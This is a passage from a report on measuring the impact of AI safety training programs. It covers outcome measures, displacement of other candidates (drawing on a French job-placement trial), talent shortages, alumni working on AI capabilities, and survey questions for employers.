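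Funding is a worse measure in AI safety than in medicine, for two reasons. Researchers at AI companies have salaries and may never apply for a grant, so the measure would miss some of the most successful alumni. The same few funders also pay for both the training programs and many independent researchers. A funder that believes in a fellowship may be more willing to fund its alumni, and those grants would then reflect the funder's existing opinion without providing new evidence.

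### Ranking the candidates

No published study has shown that an AI safety program's effect on any of these measures predicts its effect on later research. The ranking below, from most to least useful for estimating a program's effect, is therefore a judgment. It is based on how closely each measure is tied to later output, how easily a program can inflate it, and whether an evaluator can collect it for a comparison group.

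1. A full-time research job at 18 months. People have to stay in the field to contribute to it for long, and the records cover nearly everyone in both groups. It should be the main outcome for programs that aim to bring people into the field, though it can't distinguish good researchers from mediocre ones.
2. A blinded expert rating of a standard project. It is the fastest measure of research quality and the hardest to inflate. It ranks below jobs because the evidence that short projects predict later work is weak, but it should be the main outcome for programs that aim to improve skill.
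3. Publications, counted within each field over at least three years. They are closer to the final goal than a job or a test, and in one trial an early gain did persist. AI-written papers have made raw counts much less informative, so experts should also rate each person's best two.
4. Funding won. An outside judgment is worth having, but the measure misses people with salaried jobs and may simply repeat the opinion of the program's own funder.
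5. Citations. They arrive too late for most funding decisions, favor large fields and partly reflect the mentor's reputation.
6. Mentors' ratings. They may predict which fellows will do well, but near-miss applicants don't have them, so they can't show whether the fellowship made a difference.

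## Whether a placement adds a researcher to the field

A program may help a participant get a safety job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, which is called displacement. The field gains only the difference between the participant's work and the work of whoever the employer would have hired instead. Even admitting applicants by lottery and comparing winners with losers can't measure displacement, because the person who missed out on the job may never have applied to the program.

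### From placements to added researchers

Suppose that a program reports 100 placements, of which 20 would not have happened without it. Employers would have filled 70% of those 20 jobs with someone equally good and left the rest empty. The number of researchers the program adds is:

100 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 6

The cost per added researcher is therefore about 17 times the cost per placement.

The true figure could be higher than six. If the 14 runners-up would have been only 80% as productive as the people hired, the program adds the equivalent of another 2.8 researchers. Some runners-up will also find other safety jobs. If five of the 14 take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, the program has added 11 people to the field. An evaluator who asks only about the original 20 jobs would miss those five.

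### The French job-placement trial

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured displacement by varying the share of eligible job seekers offered help across 235 local job markets in France. Private agencies offered intensive job-search counseling to people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had struggled to find work for six months or more. The researchers randomly assigned each area a share of eligible people to receive the offer (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly selected who got it. The areas with no counseling showed how people fared when nobody nearby had extra help.

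The main analysis covered 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start. Eight months later, those offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas with no counseling. The net benefit of an offer was therefore about 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. After a year, the 2.5-point difference had also disappeared.

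Only some of those offered counseling took it up, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect per 1,000 people counseled. Because of the program, an estimated 36 more of those 1,000 people found long-term jobs, but 48 fewer of the roughly 2,300 people without counseling in the same areas did. An ordinary trial comparing neighbors would have produced an estimate of 57 jobs gained. The researchers caution against giving much weight to the apparent net loss of 12 jobs, because the estimates are also consistent with no net effect.

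The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow as more eligible people were offered counseling. The trial had little power to detect such a pattern because only 19% of young job seekers were eligible. Raising the share of eligible people offered counseling from 25 to 75% therefore raised the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 points. The losses were also concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

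Displacement seems to depend on the job market. J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary of the trial for policymakers, reports a loss of 7.7 points for people without counseling in the most competitive markets. Crépon and colleagues also cite a British study of a program for unemployed young people, which found no significant effect on those left out. A Danish study they cite found hints of a substantial effect.

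### When displacement is likely in AI safety

Crépon and colleagues use a model of hiring to explain these differences. If employers can expand freely, better candidates lead them to create more jobs and nobody loses out. If a shortage of managers, for example, limits expansion, extra candidates mostly compete for the same jobs. Displacement is also greater when jobs are scarce and when the people a program helps are close substitutes for those it doesn't help.

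MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers limits how many junior researchers AI safety organizations can take on, even when they have the money. Some larger organizations also had room to grow but could not get approval for more staff. If an organization has two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, it has six junior jobs whether 20 or 200 good people apply. Training another junior would not change that number, but a program that brings in a third supervisor could add four people, the supervisor and three juniors.

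Displacement is less likely when an employer would rather leave a job empty than lower its standards. The interviews suggest this is common, because organizations without time to train people look for those who need little supervision. A program that brings someone up to that standard could add a researcher even if hundreds of others applied. Independent researchers with grants don't compete for a fixed number of jobs, although they may compete for a funder's money and attention.

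The French program also mainly helped people search for jobs, whereas AI safety fellowships try to make participants better researchers. If a fellowship succeeds, the field benefits from the fellow's improved skills even when another candidate would otherwise have filled the job. The French results are therefore a reason to be cautious about placement rates, but they can't be used to estimate displacement in AI safety.

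### Whether the field lacks people or jobs

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, already listed the criticism that programs produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places, and called it a real and important concern.

In a 2026 review of what limits the field, Weronika Żurek finds a strong supply of junior technical researchers but a shortage of senior ones who can mentor them. Żurek puts the number of fellowship graduates in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, while the whole field, by one rough estimate, employs a few thousand researchers. If it employs 4,000, hiring every graduate would expand it by at least half in one year. Some graduates return to university or join another fellowship before looking for a job, but many must be competing with one another for positions.

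Other kinds of staff seem harder to find. Żurek identifies shortages of research managers, information security experts, senior operations staff and grantmakers. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and they reportedly leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. The evidence on policy jobs is limited, and Żurek found no solid data showing a shortage of founders. Żurek's review also relies heavily on publications from a few organizations, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving.

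Kidd says that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles because so many people apply. Organizers of a new program for generalists (people who run projects and organizations rather than do research) say that such jobs often attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the main requirements, while research jobs often attract dozens of qualified people. The two accounts of operations hiring could both be true, since a 2% hiring rate means 50 applicants per hire but doesn't show how many of them could do the job. The organizers have a reason to emphasize a shortage that their program is meant to fix. MATS's finding that employers can't absorb more juniors is more persuasive, because MATS trains mostly juniors and so had less reason to report it.

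Good people also appear to be scarce even at the junior level. Żurek reports that many fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies and still admit fewer people than they have room for. They may be setting the bar too high or struggling to identify the best applicants, but they evidently don't see the people they reject as being as good as those they admit.

Adding people to the field can create more jobs over several years, as juniors become supervisors and start organizations. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that the field would have grown much less without active field-building. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. But the survey can't show how many of the respondents' jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else.

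AI may change which people employers need. People interviewed by MATS Research expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people with good research judgment. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader favors putting less effort into recruiting beginners now, because AI systems may soon do research well. Another replied that beginners can contribute quickly with help from these systems. A 2026 estimate of displacement may therefore no longer hold in 2028.

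On this evidence, displacement is probably high for ordinary junior research jobs and lower for senior, security and operations jobs, so a funder should not apply one displacement rate to every placement. If employers would have filled 90% of junior research jobs anyway but only 30% of senior operations jobs, 20 placements caused by a program would add two people to the field if they were in junior research and 14 if they were in senior operations.

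### Benefits that a placement count misses

A fellowship can reduce the time employers spend screening candidates. Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, or a strong reference from a researcher they trust. A fellowship provides months of such evidence. Its value could be large even if every fellow hired displaces another candidate, because screening takes time from senior staff, who are in short supply. If an employer would normally spend five hours on each of 40 candidates but can use mentors' evaluations to narrow the list to 15, it saves 125 hours.

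Evaluators could give employers a standard mentor evaluation for a randomly chosen half of the fellows who apply, then compare the time spent on each candidate and the quality of the people hired. This would be a better test than asking employers how much time they saved. Some employers suggested four-week work trials to MATS Research, which would allow assessment of four or five times as many people but produce less research. If screening is most of what a fellowship provides, such trials may be a cheaper way to provide it.

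**Better matches.** A program may help people find safety jobs that suit them better than the ones they would have found anyway. Suppose a good policy analyst and a good engineer would each have taken the other's job and produced 0.6 units of work a year. If the program helps them into the right jobs, where they each produce 1 unit, their total output rises from 1.2 to 2 units with no change in the number of placements.

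An evaluator could check whether fellows and near-miss applicants are still in the same kind of work two years later, and ask managers to rate their performance.

**New organizations.** A founder can create jobs instead of competing for existing ones. MATS names Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs among the startups its alumni have co-founded. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, a founder of Cadenza Labs said the organization would probably not exist in any form without the program. A founder of PRISM Eval said only that it possibly would not exist without MATS, and that the program had sped it up by more than six months.

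The number of people these organizations employ overstates what they add. If a new organization hires ten researchers with a grant that would otherwise have paid for six elsewhere, it adds at most four. An evaluator should ask funders what they would have done with the money and find out where the staff worked before. If some came from other safety organizations, the evaluator should also check whether those employers replaced them.

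### Alumni who work on AI capabilities

A placement can also do harm if it leads someone to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. MATS has published the short descriptions that the three survey respondents who said they were working on capabilities gave of their work. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the initial, large-scale training of its models. Another described their work there as "alignment and pretraining". The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator.

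The category is unreliable, since two of the three people mentioned safety in these descriptions. MATS says that alumni on safety teams at large AI companies generally chose "alignment/control" in the survey, and that some also chose "capabilities". Someone may also make the opposite mistake and call their work alignment when its main effect is to make a commercial product more useful.

MATS's longer-term career data show about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, according to an online comment that appears to come from its staff. If a typical capabilities researcher does as much harm as three safety researchers do good, the net benefit from those nine people equals the work of five safety researchers. If the capabilities researcher does as much harm as eight safety researchers do good, there is no net benefit. People disagree widely about how large this harm is. The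 same commenter thought that a program could send 10 or even 100 people into capabilities for each one in safety before it did more harm than good. Another participant in the discussion worried that some safety research is harmful, because it makes current systems easier to deploy without solving the problems of more powerful ones.

Displacement reduces the harm of placing alumni in capabilities jobs as well as the benefit of placing them in safety jobs. An AI company that loses a candidate for its pretraining team can probably hire someone else, so the harm depends on how much better the alumnus is than that person. It would be inconsistent to excuse capabilities jobs for this reason while assuming that every safety job would otherwise have stayed empty.

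Programs can measure their effect on career direction by comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed admission. If 6% of alumni work on capabilities, compared with 2% of near-miss applicants, the program may have drawn people into that work. If 10% of near-miss applicants do, the program may have drawn people away from it. Evaluators should classify each job by its main tasks rather than by employer.

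### What to ask employers

In the audit of 17 programs, Laura Thomas-Walters found that none had published evidence on whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled their alumni's jobs. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and helps organizations recruit, came closest by reporting 15 cases in which an organization hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. But without that person, the organization might have hired another good candidate it was already considering.

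Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The answer options should include hiring the second choice, searching again, leaving the job unfilled and canceling it. Managers should also rate the top two candidates on the same scale before making an offer, because they may later exaggerate how much better their choice was. The evaluator could follow the second choice for a year to see whether they found a different safety job.

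Declined offers provide a check on these answers because they show what employers do when they lose their first choice. Suppose 40 candidates decline offers, and employers hire an equally rated runner-up in 28 cases. That gives a displacement rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56 to 84%. In the example at the start of this section, the number of added researchers would then be about three to nine. Employers that candidates often turn down may be unusual, so the evaluator should compare results across organizations.

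The length of vacancies shows how much time a program could save. If it helps employers fill 14 jobs three months sooner, the field gains 3.5 years of work, even if runners-up would eventually have taken all of those jobs. An evaluator needs to include searches that are still open. If six jobs take two months to fill and four are still empty after a year, the average is two months for the filled jobs but already six months for all ten.

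Employers should also record how often a search fails and why. Training more people could help if nobody suitable applied, but not if the employer lost its budget or had nobody to supervise a new hire. If the best candidates went to better-paid jobs at AI companies, higher salaries might help more than another fellowship. Organizations may overstate shortages when they want funding, so an independent evaluator should collect the records while each search is underway and publish the results by type of job.
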